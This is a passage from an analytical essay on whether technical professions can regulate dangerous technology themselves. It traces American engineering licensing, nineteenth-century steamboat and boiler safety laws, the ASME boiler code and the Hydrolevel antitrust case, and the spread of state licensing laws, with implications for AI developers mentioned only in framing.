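# Can technical professions regulate dangerous technology themselves? The record of engineering licensing and what it implies for AI developers

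## What professional self-regulation is and how to judge it

In professional self-regulation, the members of an occupation set its entry requirements and rules and discipline one another, usually under powers granted by statute. Doctors and lawyers work this way in many countries, as do engineers in the United States and Canada. Vanderbilt Law School's *Why Professional Licensing Doesn't Work* describes what some call "the grand bargain", in which the profession escapes government interference and enjoys public trust, and in return polices itself for the public's safety.

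Engineering is a good test of that bargain because an engineer's mistake can kill people the engineer never met. Some writers now want a similar arrangement for the people who build AI. Whether they are right depends partly on how well it has worked for boilers, dams, buildings and gas mains. That record is hard to judge without first distinguishing several things that go by similar names.

### Four instruments

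A new apartment building can be subject to four kinds of control. Licensing controls people by requiring them to have legal permission to do certain work. State law may require a licensed engineer to design the building's frame, for example. A technical code sets detailed rules on how a thing must be designed, built and tested. A building code is one such code, and it fixes how much weight the floors must carry, no matter who drew the plans. Under industry self-regulation, firms, as opposed to individual practitioners, set rules for themselves and one another. The companies that make the steel may have agreed on how to test each batch. Under government inspection, a city inspector who works for neither the engineer nor the steelmaker may visit the site and stop the job.

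In practice these instruments overlap. Engineers sit on the committees that write codes, legislatures turn voluntary codes into law, and inspectors check buildings against them. If a building stands for a century, it is not obvious which instrument was responsible.

Professional and industry self-regulation are especially easy to confuse because insiders make the rules in both. They differ in who owes the duty. A licensed professional owes it personally, under a statute. NiFhaolain, Hines and Nallur (2023), in *Statutory Professions in AI governance and their consequences for explainable AI*, argue that this duty takes precedence over what the professional owes an employer, whereas a company can rewrite its own ethics guidelines whenever it likes. Even with such a duty, an engineer who depends on a salary may not defy an employer.

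A licence also differs from certification, which is a voluntary mark of competence. McLaughlin, Mitchell and colleagues (2018) explain in *The State of Occupational Licensure in Michigan* that workers cannot legally practise without a required licence but can practise without a certificate, which only proves that its holder has met certain benchmarks.

Title protection laws reserve a job title but not necessarily the work. NiFhaolain and colleagues reported in 2023 that every Canadian province and territory reserved the title "software engineer", but each regulated the work in its own way. The national body for engineering regulators had found the work difficult to regulate because it overlaps with ordinary software development. Where a law protects only the title, a person can often do the same job under a different name.

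### How an American engineering licence works

Each U.S. state licenses engineers under its own statute; Wyoming passed the first in 1907. The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), whose members are the state licensing boards, publishes a template for legislatures called the *Model Law* (2023). It is a good guide to what the statutes have in common, though individual states depart from it in places.

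The template restricts both the title and the work. People need a licence or an exemption to practise engineering, offer to practise it, or give the impression of being a professional engineer. Engineering is defined broadly to include the design of buildings, products, machines, processes and systems that could affect the public's health, safety or welfare.

A licensing board grants, suspends and revokes licences. The governor appoints its members, preferably from nominees put forward by the state's engineering and surveying societies. Members of the profession usually hold most of the seats, and the engineers among them must have spent at least five years in charge of engineering projects. A few seats go to members of the public who have never held a licence. The board is funded entirely by fees, not from the state's general fund. NCEES defends this independence as a protection against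 outside influence on funding, decisions and discipline. It also means that the people the board regulates fund it and help choose its members. Other occupations have similar boards. *The Fallen Professional* (Allensworth, 2025) counts over 1,500 licensing boards across all American occupations, with most places filled by volunteers from the regulated industries.

To become a professional engineer (PE), a person first earns a four-year engineering degree, normally from a programme that the accreditation body ABET has approved. Around graduation, they take the Fundamentals of Engineering exam, which has 110 multiple-choice questions and lasts five hours and twenty minutes, according to *PE Certification*, a guide from the electrical engineers' society IEEE. Those who pass become engineer interns, a title that carries no authority to practise. They then complete four years of increasingly responsible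 work, which a licensed engineer must verify. A master's degree cuts the four years to three, and a doctorate can cut them to two.

The second exam, Principles and Practice of Engineering, covers the candidate's own branch. Some states, including Florida, let candidates take it early, though the Florida board's *Why Become a Licensed Engineer?* warns that first-time candidates pass more often with two to four years of experience. Licensed engineers volunteer to write the exam questions, according to the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE). The applicant also needs five references and a good reputation. At nearly every step, existing members of the profession judge whether the applicant is fit to join.

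A new PE mainly gets a stamp, which shows the engineer's name, licence number and state. According to NSPE, only a licensed engineer may sign and seal engineering plans and submit them to a public authority for approval, so a developer who needs that approval has to find an engineer willing to seal the plans. Under Alabama's rules, reproduced in a survey of the states by the law firm Baker Donelson, an engineer who seals a document vouches that it complies with the profession's code of ethics and accepts responsibility for it.

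An engineer who seals plans must have been in responsible charge of the work. NCEES defines responsible charge as "direct control and personal supervision" of the work. Unlicensed staff can do much of the labour under that supervision, so one signature can cover a large team's output. Some tasks, such as pure computer drafting and laboratory testing, do not count as engineering at all (Construction Specifications Institute, 2024). Sealing plans that other people prepared without such supervision is a disciplinary offence.

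An engineering licence expires unless the engineer renews it by paying a fee and, where the board requires it, showing evidence of continuing education. John Greenhalge, who runs Ohio's board, wrote in NCEES's *Licensure Exchange* (2025) that the purpose of this education is to keep engineers up with "accepted standards of practice and care". The courses vary, and Greenhalge has come across one on the structural analysis of Noah's Ark.

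Anyone may file a written complaint. The board or one of its committees decides whether to bring charges. Unless the board dismisses or settles the charges, it hears the case itself, and members who served on the investigating committee may not vote. The accused engineer gets at least 30 days' notice and may bring a lawyer and cross-examine witnesses. Grounds for discipline include negligence, incompetence and work outside the engineer's area of competence. If a majority of the board sustains the charges, it can reprimand or fine the engineer, impose probation, or suspend or revoke the licence. The engineer can appeal to a court. The board has fewer powers over someone who never had a licence, mainly imposing fines and costs and asking a court to forbid the conduct.

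*Doctors Playing Lawyers* (Allensworth and Gallagher, 2025) calls professional discipline a "giant unexplained exception" in American law. The accused person's fellow professionals decide these cases, while judges and juries decide almost every other kind of accusation.

An injured person can also sue for negligence, in which case the court compensates the victim, while the board tries to prevent further injuries. In both processes, as NiFhaolain and colleagues point out, professionals have to justify their decisions to the satisfaction of experts in the field. The usual malpractice test, which lawyers call customary care, judges professionals by what competent members of their own profession do. The rules of the New Jersey Department of Law and Public Safety (1998) likewise made engineers who applied their seal responsible under the standards of practice that the profession accepted at the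 time. This is fair to individuals, who should not be blamed for missing what no one yet knew, but it also means that an engineer who does something dangerous has met the standard if the whole profession does the same.

### Why restrict who may do the work

One argument for licensing is that most people cannot tell a good surgeon from a bad one until it is too late, so the state screens practitioners for them. *License to Compete* (Furman 2016), testimony to a US Senate subcommittee by the chairman of the Council of Economic Advisers, held that the case for licensing is strongest where a bad practitioner can do serious harm or where customers cannot easily judge quality beforehand. Few people would board an airliner with an unlicensed pilot. A bad florist does less harm, and customers can inspect the flowers before buying them.

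Milton Friedman (1962), in *Capitalism and Freedom*, made the classic objection. Members of a trade care intensely about who may enter it, while their customers have many other concerns, so the members push hardest for a licensing law and end up running it. The people it shuts out take up other work and lose interest in fighting it. The result, Friedman wrote, is "invariably control over entry by members of the occupation itself", and with it a monopoly. One of his examples was the American Medical Association's recommendation that states admit only citizens to medical practice, a rule with no visible connection to the quality of treatment. Friedman thought that a shortage of doctors could also lower the standard of care, because patients who cannot get a trained doctor may turn to somebody with no training.

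Friedman's remedy for the client's ignorance was certification. He thought people should be given the information and left free to choose an uncertified practitioner if they still preferred one. If insiders make their certificate too scarce and expensive, customers can hire uncertified practitioners instead, which limits the damage a self-interested profession can do.

This reply is strong when the person who chooses is also the person who gets hurt, but much weaker when others bear the risk. Suppose a landowner hires a cheap engineer to build a dam above a town. The landowner may know exactly how qualified the engineer is, save money and enjoy the reservoir for twenty years. The people in the town didn't choose the engineer, see a certificate or share the savings. Better information for the client doesn't protect them, and neither does the engineer's reputation, which depends on satisfied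 clients. Client and engineer may even agree that an adequate spillway costs too much. Harm to strangers is the other argument for licensing, and it matters more for dangerous technology than the client's ignorance does.

The townspeople could sue, and in principle the threat of damages should make everybody careful. But a flood can cost far more than a small engineering firm could pay, and compensation comes only after people have died. Compulsory insurance solves part of this problem. NiFhaolain and colleagues found that members of 69 of Ireland's 229 regulated professions must carry it, all in work that affects people's health, safety or rights.

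Still, danger to strangers is a reason for some form of compulsion, and a licence is only one form. Lee McGrath of the Institute for Justice drew up a hierarchy of regulatory options, which the Cato Institute has discussed and extended, so that legislators would consider more than a licence or nothing. A state could let anybody design dams and then send an inspector to check each one against a code. Licensing the designer as well is justified only if much of what makes a dam safe is judgment that no code fully captures and that an inspector may not be able to check in time. That is more plausible for some technologies than for others. Licensing also requires that the profession know what safe practice is. Where practitioners still disagree about that, an exam can test little more than familiarity with current opinion.

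### Five questions for every case

The same five questions apply to failures as different as a burst boiler and a faulty program: what failed, who wrote the new rule, who faced punishment, whom the rule did not cover, and whether harm decreased afterwards.

The cause of a failure matters because licensing can prevent only some failures. If a bridge collapses because its designer could not do the calculations, an exam might have kept that designer off the project. If the designer did the calculations correctly but a manager overruled them, an exam would not have helped, and the relevant question is whether the designer had the power to refuse. If nobody at the time understood the danger, the remedy is research, perhaps followed by a better design code.

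Practitioners are often the only people who know enough to write a workable rule, but they also have to follow it and may profit from it. It therefore matters whether engineers, manufacturers, insurers or legislators wrote it. It also matters who can be punished for breaking it, because a board can end an engineer's career while leaving the company that gave the orders unaffected.

Only about 28% of engineers in the United States are licensed, or more than 500,000 out of 1.8 million, by NSPE's figures. One reason is the industrial exemption, a rule in most states that lets engineers work on their employer's own products or facilities without a licence.

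Whether harm fell is the hardest of the five questions to answer. New safety rules tend to follow disasters, and an exceptionally bad year is usually followed by a better one even without a new law. Materials also improve, insurers make new demands, and a licensing law may come with a new code and new inspectors. A drop in deaths after the law passed is therefore weak evidence that licensing caused it. A comparison with places that had no such law in the same years is much better evidence, but such studies are scarce. Furman told the senators that scholars had examined only a handful of specific licensing requirements.

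## Steam boilers: from explosions to a technical code, 1800 to 1915 and after

A steam boiler is a closed metal vessel in which a fire turns water into steam. Higher pressure gets more work out of the same fuel, but it also makes an explosion more violent if the metal fails. James Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton, who held the key patent on the improved steam engine, kept to pressures of 5 to 15 pounds per square inch (psi). Watt refused to go higher because he thought the risk of explosion unacceptable. The computer scientist Nancy Leveson describes this history in an essay comparing boilers with software, reprinted in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021).

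Watt could hold the trade to low pressure only until his patent expired in 1800. Oliver Evans in the United States and Richard Trevithick in England soon designed high-pressure engines. Watt campaigned against them, and Trevithick complained that Boulton and Watt were exaggerating his accidents to the newspapers. Leveson thinks the campaign slowed the spread of high pressure in England. Cheap coal may also have contributed. Fressoz, in *The Political Economy of Safety Standards*, finds that French manufacturers switched sooner because coal cost them more.

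Either way, Watt could only delay the change. Once his patent expired, nobody could stop a less careful engineer from taking the work he turned down.

### Exploding steamboats and the first federal safety laws

American steamboats were the first large market for high-pressure engines, especially on the Mississippi and the Ohio, where fuel was plentiful and skilled labour was scarce. The US Commissioner of Patents estimated that 233 steamboat explosions killed 2,562 people between 1816 and 1848.

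Most of these boats blew up at or near a dock, as Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994) explain in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*. Crews kept the fires burning during stops to avoid having to raise steam again. But the pumps that fed the boilers ran off the main shaft, so they stopped when the paddle wheels did. As the water level fell, the fire heated bare metal and weakened it. Rivermen knew that low water and explosions went together, but not why. The "engineer" on a steamboat operated the machinery but did not design it, and some had served an apprenticeship of only three months.

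In 1830 the steamboat *Helen McGregor* exploded near Memphis and killed about 60 people. The House of Representatives asked the Treasury to investigate, and the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, to run experiments. Historians regard this as the first federal grant for scientific research. Between 1831 and 1836 a team under Alexander Dallas Bache, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, tested boilers and blew some of them up in a quarry outside Philadelphia.

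The experiments disproved two popular theories of boiler explosions. Bache's team showed that water in an overheated boiler did not split into hydrogen and oxygen, so the explosions could not be blamed on hydrogen produced that way. The team also found that pumping water into a boiler full of very hot steam lowered the pressure, and that more water lowered it further. This contradicted the theory that the water flashed into vapour and burst the shell. They also found that a boiler could explode without any sudden rise in pressure, so a steady gauge did not prove that the boiler was safe.

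Few people on the rivers read any of this. The Institute published the report in its journal and printed only 500 separate copies. The findings reached a wider public in 1849, when the Commissioner of Patents included long abstracts of them in a report with a print run of 10,000. Even then some engineers were not interested. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt 2008) retells a captain's account of the *Knoxville*, which blew up at New Orleans in December 1850. Earlier that day a boy had offered the boat's engineer a pamphlet on explosions, but the engineer declined it, saying that he understood his business.

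Opponents of regulation argued that self-interest would keep steamboats safe, because an explosion would destroy the owners' property and endanger the crew. A committee of the U.S. Congress replied that steamboat owners were generally groups of investors who ran their boats through agents. In April 1838 the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed 151 people. Three months later Congress passed the first federal safety law, the *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers*.

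This Act required owners to have their boilers inspected every six months, but it set no test. A federal judge appointed the inspector at the owner's request, and the inspector only had to certify that, in his opinion, the boiler was "sound and fit for use". The owner paid him $5 for each inspection, which was his only income from the job. Owners also had to employ "experienced and skilful engineers", but Congress didn't define either word. The penalties were stricter on paper. A crew member whose negligence killed somebody faced up to ten years' hard labour, and in a civil suit the explosion itself counted as evidence of negligence until the owner proved otherwise. But Langlois and colleagues report that few victims sued, partly because many owners had too little money to be worth suing.

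In August 1852 the U.S. Congress passed a much stronger law for passenger steamers. Inspectors now had to test every boiler once a year by filling it with water and pumping the pressure up to one and a half times the working pressure. The law capped the working pressure at 110 psi for a new boiler 42 inches across with quarter-inch iron plates, and inspectors rated other boilers by comparing their strength with that one. Boats also needed a reliable supply of water to the boilers "whether such vessel is in motion or not", which addressed the explosions at the docks.

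Congress also changed how inspectors were paid. Boat owners still paid $20 to $35 a year, depending on the size of the boat, but the money now went to the customs collector, and the government paid the inspectors a fixed amount. An inspector who took anything extra lost the post. The President chose nine supervising inspectors for their knowledge of steam. They oversaw the local inspectors and met every year to write rules.

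The same law required steamboat engineers to hold a licence. The inspectors examined each applicant's character, habits, knowledge and experience, and issued a one-year certificate. They could revoke it for negligence or lack of skill, subject to appeal. Anyone who hired an unlicensed engineer, or worked as one, forfeited $100. Steamboat owners had lobbied for licensing. Langlois and colleagues suggest the owners may have wanted to shift the cost of training and screening onto the government and the engineers, or to stop rivals from saving money by hiring unqualified men.

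Two duties attached to this licence bear on whether a professional can stand up to an employer. Engineers had to point out defects to the inspectors, and lost their licences if they did not. If the engineer on watch thought the machinery made it unsafe to go on, the boat had to stop unless the captain overruled the engineer. If the captain did so, the captain and the owners became liable for every resulting injury to a passenger, however careful they had been.

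This was government licensing, not professional self-regulation, since federal inspectors set the examination and handled the discipline. Licences for the engineers who design things came half a century later. In 1853 *Scientific American* complained in "Steamboat Inspectors" that the inspectors had been "too free and easy" with owners who missed the deadline for compliance. Engineers, by contrast, objected to government interference in their work. By 1855 the Treasury had installed the Evans safety guard on hundreds of boats, to warn of an unsafe boiler even if the engineer was careless. According to Bernhardt, the engineers called it "humbug" and a threat to their control of their own machinery, and by the early 1860s their resistance had ended its use. They had an obvious interest in opposing the guard, but they may also have been right, since it apparently did not work well.

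### How much the 1852 Act achieved

Steamboats are usually said to have been disastrously dangerous until Congress regulated them. *Gently Down the Stream (2002)*, a Harvard student paper, credits the inspections and boiler specifications of the 1838 and 1852 Acts with a dramatic fall in explosions and deaths. Langlois and colleagues tested this account on the western rivers from 1825 to 1860. They divided explosions and deaths by the miles that passengers and crew travelled, which matters because traffic grew from about 50 million person-miles in 1825 to nearly 2.8 billion in 1860.

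The risk was falling long before the government did anything effective. By their figures, explosions per million person-miles fell 80%, from an annual average of about 0.044 in 1825–29 to about 0.009 in 1847–51. The public still saw more explosions, because there were so many more boats. The same tables imply four in 1825 and sixteen in 1850.

Several things could explain the early improvement. Mechanics made many small advances in boilers and engines. Shortly before 1852, boats widely adopted the "doctor pump", which could feed the boilers while the boat stood still. Ownership also became more concentrated, which may have given owners more reason to supervise their crews.

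To separate the laws from this trend, the economists ran a regression on the logarithm of the accident rate. It allowed for the passage of time, the average age of the fleet and how crowded the boats were, and then asked whether the rate shifted after each Act. For the 1838 Act they found no statistically significant effect. For the 1852 Act the coefficient was −1.049 for explosions and −1.755 for deaths. Because these are changes in a logarithm, they have to be converted:

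- Explosions: e^(−1.049) ≈ 0.35, so the rate was about 65% lower than it would otherwise have been.
- Deaths: e^(−1.755) ≈ 0.17, so the rate was about 83% lower.

These estimates are imprecise because they rest on only 36 years of data. The reported t-statistic for explosions implies a 95% range of roughly 34% to 81%. But the timing points to the law. The economists found no significant effect when they tested 1848 or 1850 as the date of the change, and a weaker effect when they tested 1854 or 1856. This counts against the idea that the doctor pump and similar improvements caused the whole drop, since these improvements were already spreading before the Act.

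They also projected the trend before the Act forward to estimate what would have happened without it. For 1853, the first year under the new rules, the projected rate was 0.00950 explosions per million person-miles, and the actual rate was 0.00218. At that year's level of traffic, those rates amount to about 22 expected explosions and 5 actual ones. Over the eight years to 1860, the same calculation gives about 131 expected and 47 actual. The gap narrowed over time, to about 10 expected and 6 actual in 1860. On this projection, part of the Act's effect was to bring forward an improvement that was already coming.

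The study is a first draft from 1994, and its tables are not fully consistent. For example, the explosion rate for 1854 is 0.00429 in one table and 0.00476 in another. Discrepancies of that size would not overturn the result.

A more serious limitation for judging licensing is that the 1852 Act introduced yearly tests, a pressure limit, salaried inspectors and engineers' licences at the same time. Langlois and colleagues give most of the credit to the pressure tests, but their regression cannot separate the effects of these measures. They also suspect that government research on boilers did more for safety overall than government rules. The Act is therefore good evidence that testing, independent inspection and licensing together can save lives quickly, but it does not show how much the licences contributed.

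### Private inspection in Britain and state standards in France

Britain relied on steam users to arrange the inspection of land boilers. In 1855 the engineer William Fairbairn and a group of manufacturers founded what became the Manchester Steam Users' Association, whose inspectors visited members' boilers and gave advice. The association was also an early case of industry regulating itself to keep the state out, and Fairbairn was unusually frank about this. Bartrip, in *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain*, quotes his admission that another purpose was to remove "any pretence for Government inspection".

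The Association at first refused to offer insurance, arguing that it would make owners careless. Its chief engineer left in 1859 to found a company that did offer it, and insurers soon had far more customers than the Association. The insurers took prevention seriously. One charged 17 shillings a year per boiler for inspection and only 3 shillings for insurance, according to Fressoz. In the 1860s, about 6 in 10,000 British boilers exploded each year, compared with about 2 in 10,000 of those that insurers inspected.

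That comparison makes the insurers look more effective than they were, because the firms that signed up tended to be the careful ones. Other firms could stay out, and in 1870 fewer than a fifth of British boilers were under private inspection. Inspectors also had no power to shut down a bad boiler. The chairman of one insurer told a parliamentary committee that boilers had stayed in use after his company refused to go on insuring them, sometimes with disastrous results. The law of negligence did not make up for these weaknesses. One boiler-maker told the committee that "nobody seems to suffer very much except those who are hurt by the explosion". The parliamentary committee, whose chairman also sat on the committee of the Manchester Association, nevertheless rejected compulsory inspection.

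In 1882 Parliament only required owners to report explosions, which the Board of Trade could then investigate. The trade unions wanted compulsory certificates for the workers who tended boilers but did not get them. Yet deaths had been falling since about 1870 without compulsory licensing of boiler operators, even though the number of boilers kept growing. Fressoz credits the insurers' inspections. Bartrip is less sure, and also points to mild steel, better riveting, better medical care and a new employers' liability law.

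France, by contrast, began with state regulation. In 1823, when the country had only a couple of hundred steam engines, the government imposed safety standards devised by the Academy of Sciences. By 1828 the rules included a formula that set the minimum thickness of a boiler's walls from its diameter and pressure. State mining engineers enforced the rules, but they came only once a year, looked only at the outside of the boiler, and mostly checked that the required devices were present. British insurers inspected the inside of boilers and tracked corrosion. The French government dropped the thickness rule in 1865 and left more and more of the inspection to owners' associations. By the end of the century the two countries' systems looked much alike and had similar explosion rates.

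Fressoz gives explosion and death rates for 1882–92, and dividing deaths by explosions shows how deadly a typical explosion was:

| Country | Explosions per 10,000 boilers | Deaths per 10,000 boilers | Deaths per explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 2.2 | 1.4 | 0.64 |
| France | 4.8 | 4.7 | 0.98 |
| United Kingdom | 4.9 | 2.4 | 0.49 |
| United States | 20 | 29 | 1.45 |

The British rates are uncertain because nobody had counted the boilers. But the American rate is about four times the British and French rates, too large a difference for bad statistics to explain. One reason was that many American boilers stood in remote sawmills with poor machinery and little supervision. Another was that the 1852 Act covered only passenger steamers, and not ferries or tugs. There was no general safety standard for boilers on land. A specialist insurer in Hartford, Connecticut, had been inspecting boilers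 since 1867, but it never attracted enough customers to do what its British counterparts had done. According to Leveson, boiler explosions killed 14 people in Britain and 383 in the United States in 1905.

### The Grover explosion and the ASME code

Fifty-eight of those Americans died in one shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, where more than 400 people worked. The R. B. Grover company had installed a new boiler two years earlier. The New England Historical Society says that in March 1905 the operators shut it down for maintenance after a hard winter and switched back to an older one. At 7:50 one morning the old boiler exploded and tore through the four-storey building. The City of Brockton's *The Grover Disaster* (2018) says the floors fell on one another and trapped the survivors under timber and machinery, where the fire reached them.

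Sources disagree about the date of the explosion and the number of injured. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) gives March 10 and counts 117 injured. The city and "The Brockton Boiler Explosion" (1905) both give March 20. That date is almost certainly right, since the Hartford insurer published the article in *The Locomotive* the month after the explosion.

Massachusetts responded in 1907 with a law that led to detailed rules for building and inspecting boilers, and Ohio adopted rules in 1911. A manufacturer that sold boilers in several states could now expect different requirements in each. ASME began work on a single code in 1911 and published it in 1915. The first edition had 114 pages. By 2001 the code had grown to more than 16,000 pages, and over 800 volunteers were working on it at any one time. ASME picks them for their expertise, and they include metallurgists, chemists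 and civil engineers as well as mechanical engineers.

The code is the most successful set of rules written by engineers in this history, but ASME has no power to enforce it. Forty-nine of the fifty states and every Canadian province have now made parts of it compulsory by writing them into law. Compliance is checked by authorised inspectors, who usually work for an insurer or a government, not the manufacturer. A manufacturer that wants to put ASME's mark on a boiler needs an inspector to examine it during construction and sign the paperwork. Manufacturers cannot opt out, whereas most British boiler owners did in 1870.

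It is harder to say how many lives the code itself saved. ASME calls the safety record of equipment built to it "outstanding", but offers no explosion rates from before and after 1915. A fall in total deaths would not prove that the code worked, because factories were replacing their steam engines with electric motors in the same decades and had fewer boilers that could explode. Better steel and welding would also have reduced explosions. The code very plausibly made boilers safer, given what testing and inspection had done on the rivers, but the evidence for its effect is weaker than the evidence for the effect of the 1852 Act.

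### A code in the hands of a competitor

Engineers who know enough to write a boiler code often work for companies that sell boiler parts. *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel Corp* (1982) was a US Supreme Court case about two such engineers who abused their position.

The product was a low-water fuel cutoff, which stops the fuel when the water in a boiler gets dangerously low. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for decades. In the mid-1960s a small rival, Hydrolevel, introduced a version with a time delay, and in early 1971 it won over Brooklyn Union Gas, an important McDonnell & Miller customer.

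John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. James and some colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, who worked for the Hartford boiler insurer. James and Hardin then drafted a letter asking ASME whether a cutoff with a time delay met the code, and worded it to get a negative answer. Another McDonnell & Miller executive signed it. ASME's staff followed the normal procedure and passed the letter to Hardin as chairman, so he answered a question he had helped to write. By treating the reply as "unofficial", he avoided showing it to the rest of the subcommittee. An ASME staff member signed the reply without checking it, and it went out on ASME stationery.

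According to the reply, a time delay left "no positive assurance" that the water would stay at a safe level. The code did not imply this. It specified only where the water level must be when the fuel stopped, and a cutoff placed slightly higher could include a short delay and still stop the fuel in time. But McDonnell & Miller's salesmen told customers that Hydrolevel's product failed the ASME code, and customers took the claim seriously because most states enforced that code.

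ASME had several chances to put this right. Hydrolevel complained in 1972, by which time James had become chairman of the subcommittee. ASME replied that the code did not forbid time delays, but it also confirmed the intent of the earlier letter and added a warning that James had suggested. Hydrolevel's sales still suffered. In 1974, after the *Wall Street Journal* reported the story, ASME's Professional Practice Committee investigated and concluded that all the society's officials had acted properly. It never discovered that James had helped write the original question, which came out in 1975 when he testified before a Senate subcommittee. Hydrolevel sued, and before the trial it sold off everything except the lawsuit itself, for salvage value.

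The Supreme Court held ASME liable under the antitrust laws. ASME argued that it had neither approved the scheme nor gained from it. Justice Blackmun wrote for the majority that ASME was liable regardless of what it knew or who profited, because Hardin had acted with "apparent authority", meaning that outsiders reasonably took his letter to have ASME's backing. The Court left open how it would treat a challenge to an honest interpretation of a code if that interpretation had reasonable support on safety grounds.

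Three justices dissented. Justice Powell, one of them, noted that ASME received between 20,000 and 30,000 inquiries a year about the boiler code alone, that volunteers handled most of them, and that one fraudulent answer had exposed the society to triple damages. Justice Blackmun, writing for the majority, thought only ASME could supervise the people who answered in its name. If it were liable only for acts it had approved, he reasoned, it would be safest knowing as little as possible about what they did.

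## How American engineers came to be licensed, 1907 to 1950

The boiler code set rules for boilers, but their designers still needed no licence. When the Grover factory exploded in 1905, almost anyone in the United States could claim to be an engineer and sell the design of a bridge or a dam. By 1950 every state restricted in some way who could do so. Most states acted for less dramatic reasons than the fatal structural failures that are usually said to have forced the change. McGuirt (2007), in *The Professional Engineering Century*, an article in NSPE's magazine marking a hundred years of licensing, claims that disasters led to licensing only in "some cases" and names two, California and Texas.

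### Bad maps in Wyoming

In 1903 Clarence Johnston became state engineer of Wyoming, where anyone who wanted state water for irrigation had to file a map of the streams, canals, reservoirs and land involved. Johnston found that "lawyers, notaries, and others" were drawing these maps and signing them as engineers or surveyors, which left the state's water records confused and inaccurate. He and some colleagues drafted a bill to require a licence. People who had profited from the lack of rules fought it, but the legislature passed it in 1907. NCEES's *The History of the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying* (2020) quotes a letter in which Johnston recalled "a most astonishing change" in the maps within a few months. Johnston was not a neutral judge of the law, since he had helped write it and then served as secretary of the new board, but the maps he described came to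 his own office.

Luna (2020), in *Catalysts for Regulation and Licensure in Engineering in the United States*, cites mining permits rather than water rights as the cause, but Johnston's letter is better evidence. The letter also fits an account from the period. Goodell (1922), in *Civil Engineers' Attitude Toward Licensing Engineers*, recalled that some early irrigation works in the far West were planned so badly that water rights became uncertain and a few of the works failed completely. Legislatures there responded by reserving such designs for engineers who had satisfied a board of examiners. Goodell mentions wasted water and lost money, but no deaths. Still, a bad map could hurt neighbours who had never hired its maker, because their water rights depended on the same records.

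### Sixteen states in three years

Louisiana followed in 1908, Illinois began licensing structural engineers in 1915, and Florida passed the first law to cover every branch of engineering in 1917. Then, according to NCEES's timeline, a third of the states passed laws within three years:

| Year | States | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 1919 | Colorado, Idaho, Iowa, Michigan, Nevada, Oregon | 6 |
| 1920 | New York, Virginia | 2 |
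| 1921 | Arizona, Indiana, Minnesota, New Jersey, North Carolina, Pennsylvania, Tennessee, West Virginia | 8 |

NCEES mentions no local collapse or explosion as a cause of any of these laws, and Oregon's licensing board, OSBEELS, mentions none in its account of its own founding. The Minnesota Legislature's *An act to regulate the practice of architecture, professional engineering* (1921) begins with a promise to "safeguard life, health and property", but any licensing law needed a purpose of that kind, because states license occupations under their general power to protect the public.

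The people who campaigned for the laws complained mostly about incompetence and waste. Their explanations are a useful check on anniversary histories, which might leave out an embarrassing failure. M. T. Calef, who got Indiana's law through the legislature, blamed the state constitution of 1851, which required only that a county surveyor be a qualified voter. In *The Relation of the State Registration Law to County Engineers*, he put the resulting losses on public works at millions of dollars.

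Ohio's engineers had been trying for about twenty years to get a licensing law passed, without success. Bradbury (1919), in *Discussion of Proposed Legislation Providing for Registration of Engineers and Architects*, gave four reasons to keep trying. The first was that incompetent men were winning public engineering posts. The second was that licensing had worked well in other professions. The third was that Ohio's engineers could not practise in states that had licensing laws, while engineers from those states could compete in Ohio. The fourth was that a law would probably pass eventually, so engineers should write it themselves.

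The complaint about competition helps explain why so many states passed licensing laws at the same time. Each new law shut out engineers from neighbouring states and gave them a reason to want a law in their own state.

Florida's law came out of a similar campaign. Todd (2017), a former member of the Florida board, writes that unqualified people were doing much of the state's engineering, and that Tampa and Miami employed no engineers to plan or design public works. Florida's engineers founded a society in December 1916, appointed a committee to draft a bill in February, and had their law by May. Todd says many railway bridges and dams had failed around the country since the Civil War, but names none in Florida.

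Some deadly failures produced no licensing law. Massachusetts wrote boiler rules soon after the Grover explosion but did not license engineers until 1941, even though a badly designed molasses tank had burst in Boston in January 1919 and killed 21 people.

### The St. Francis Dam and the New London school

Both cases McGuirt names are real. The city of Los Angeles finished the St. Francis Dam in 1926 to store drinking water. On March 12, 1928, the city's chief water engineer, William Mulholland, inspected a leak and judged the dam safe. It failed just before midnight and flooded the Santa Clara River valley. McGuirt says the flood killed more than 500 people, Luna says about 400, and other counts come to about 430. The exact number can't be known because the water carried some bodies out to sea and nobody had a full list of the farm workers living along the river.

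The next year California created a board to license civil engineers and set up a dam safety programme that covered dams owned by cities. According to Luna, the investigation did not settle the cause of the failure. The coroner's jury nevertheless concluded that nobody should build and run a great dam on one person's judgment, however eminent that person. A licence would not have addressed that objection. Mulholland was self-taught, but he was one of the most admired water engineers in the country, and a board of fellow engineers would almost certainly have licensed him. An outside review of the design would have had a better chance of catching the mistake.

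California's licence also stayed narrow. *Registration*, an article for Caltech alumni written when 38 states had licensing laws, complained that California still registered only civil engineers and that repeated efforts to add the other branches of engineering had failed.

On March 18, 1937, natural gas exploded beneath a school in New London, Texas, and killed about 300 people, most of them children. The school had been saving money by drawing waste gas from an oil company's line. The gas had no smell, so nobody noticed it collecting under the building. McGuirt reports that people attributed the leak to faulty engineering. That year Texas passed one law creating a licensing board for engineers and another requiring gas suppliers to add a strong-smelling chemical. The smell was the more direct remedy, since it warns people of a leak no matter who installed the pipes.

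Luna thinks the disasters sped up the passage of laws that could take more than four years of discussion elsewhere. That is plausible, but the evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim. Texas was already later than most states. NCEES counted 35 states with laws in 1935, and Luna counts 40 by the time of the explosion. The remaining states also passed laws, the last being Montana in 1947.

### The Quebec Bridge and the iron ring

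On August 29, 1907, the same year Wyoming passed its law, Canada's unfinished Quebec Bridge fell into the St. Lawrence River and killed 75 workers. It was to have the longest span in the world. A royal commission of three engineers reported in 1908 that steel members along the bottom of the structure had buckled under compression. The designers had lengthened the main span without properly recalculating how much the bridge would weigh.

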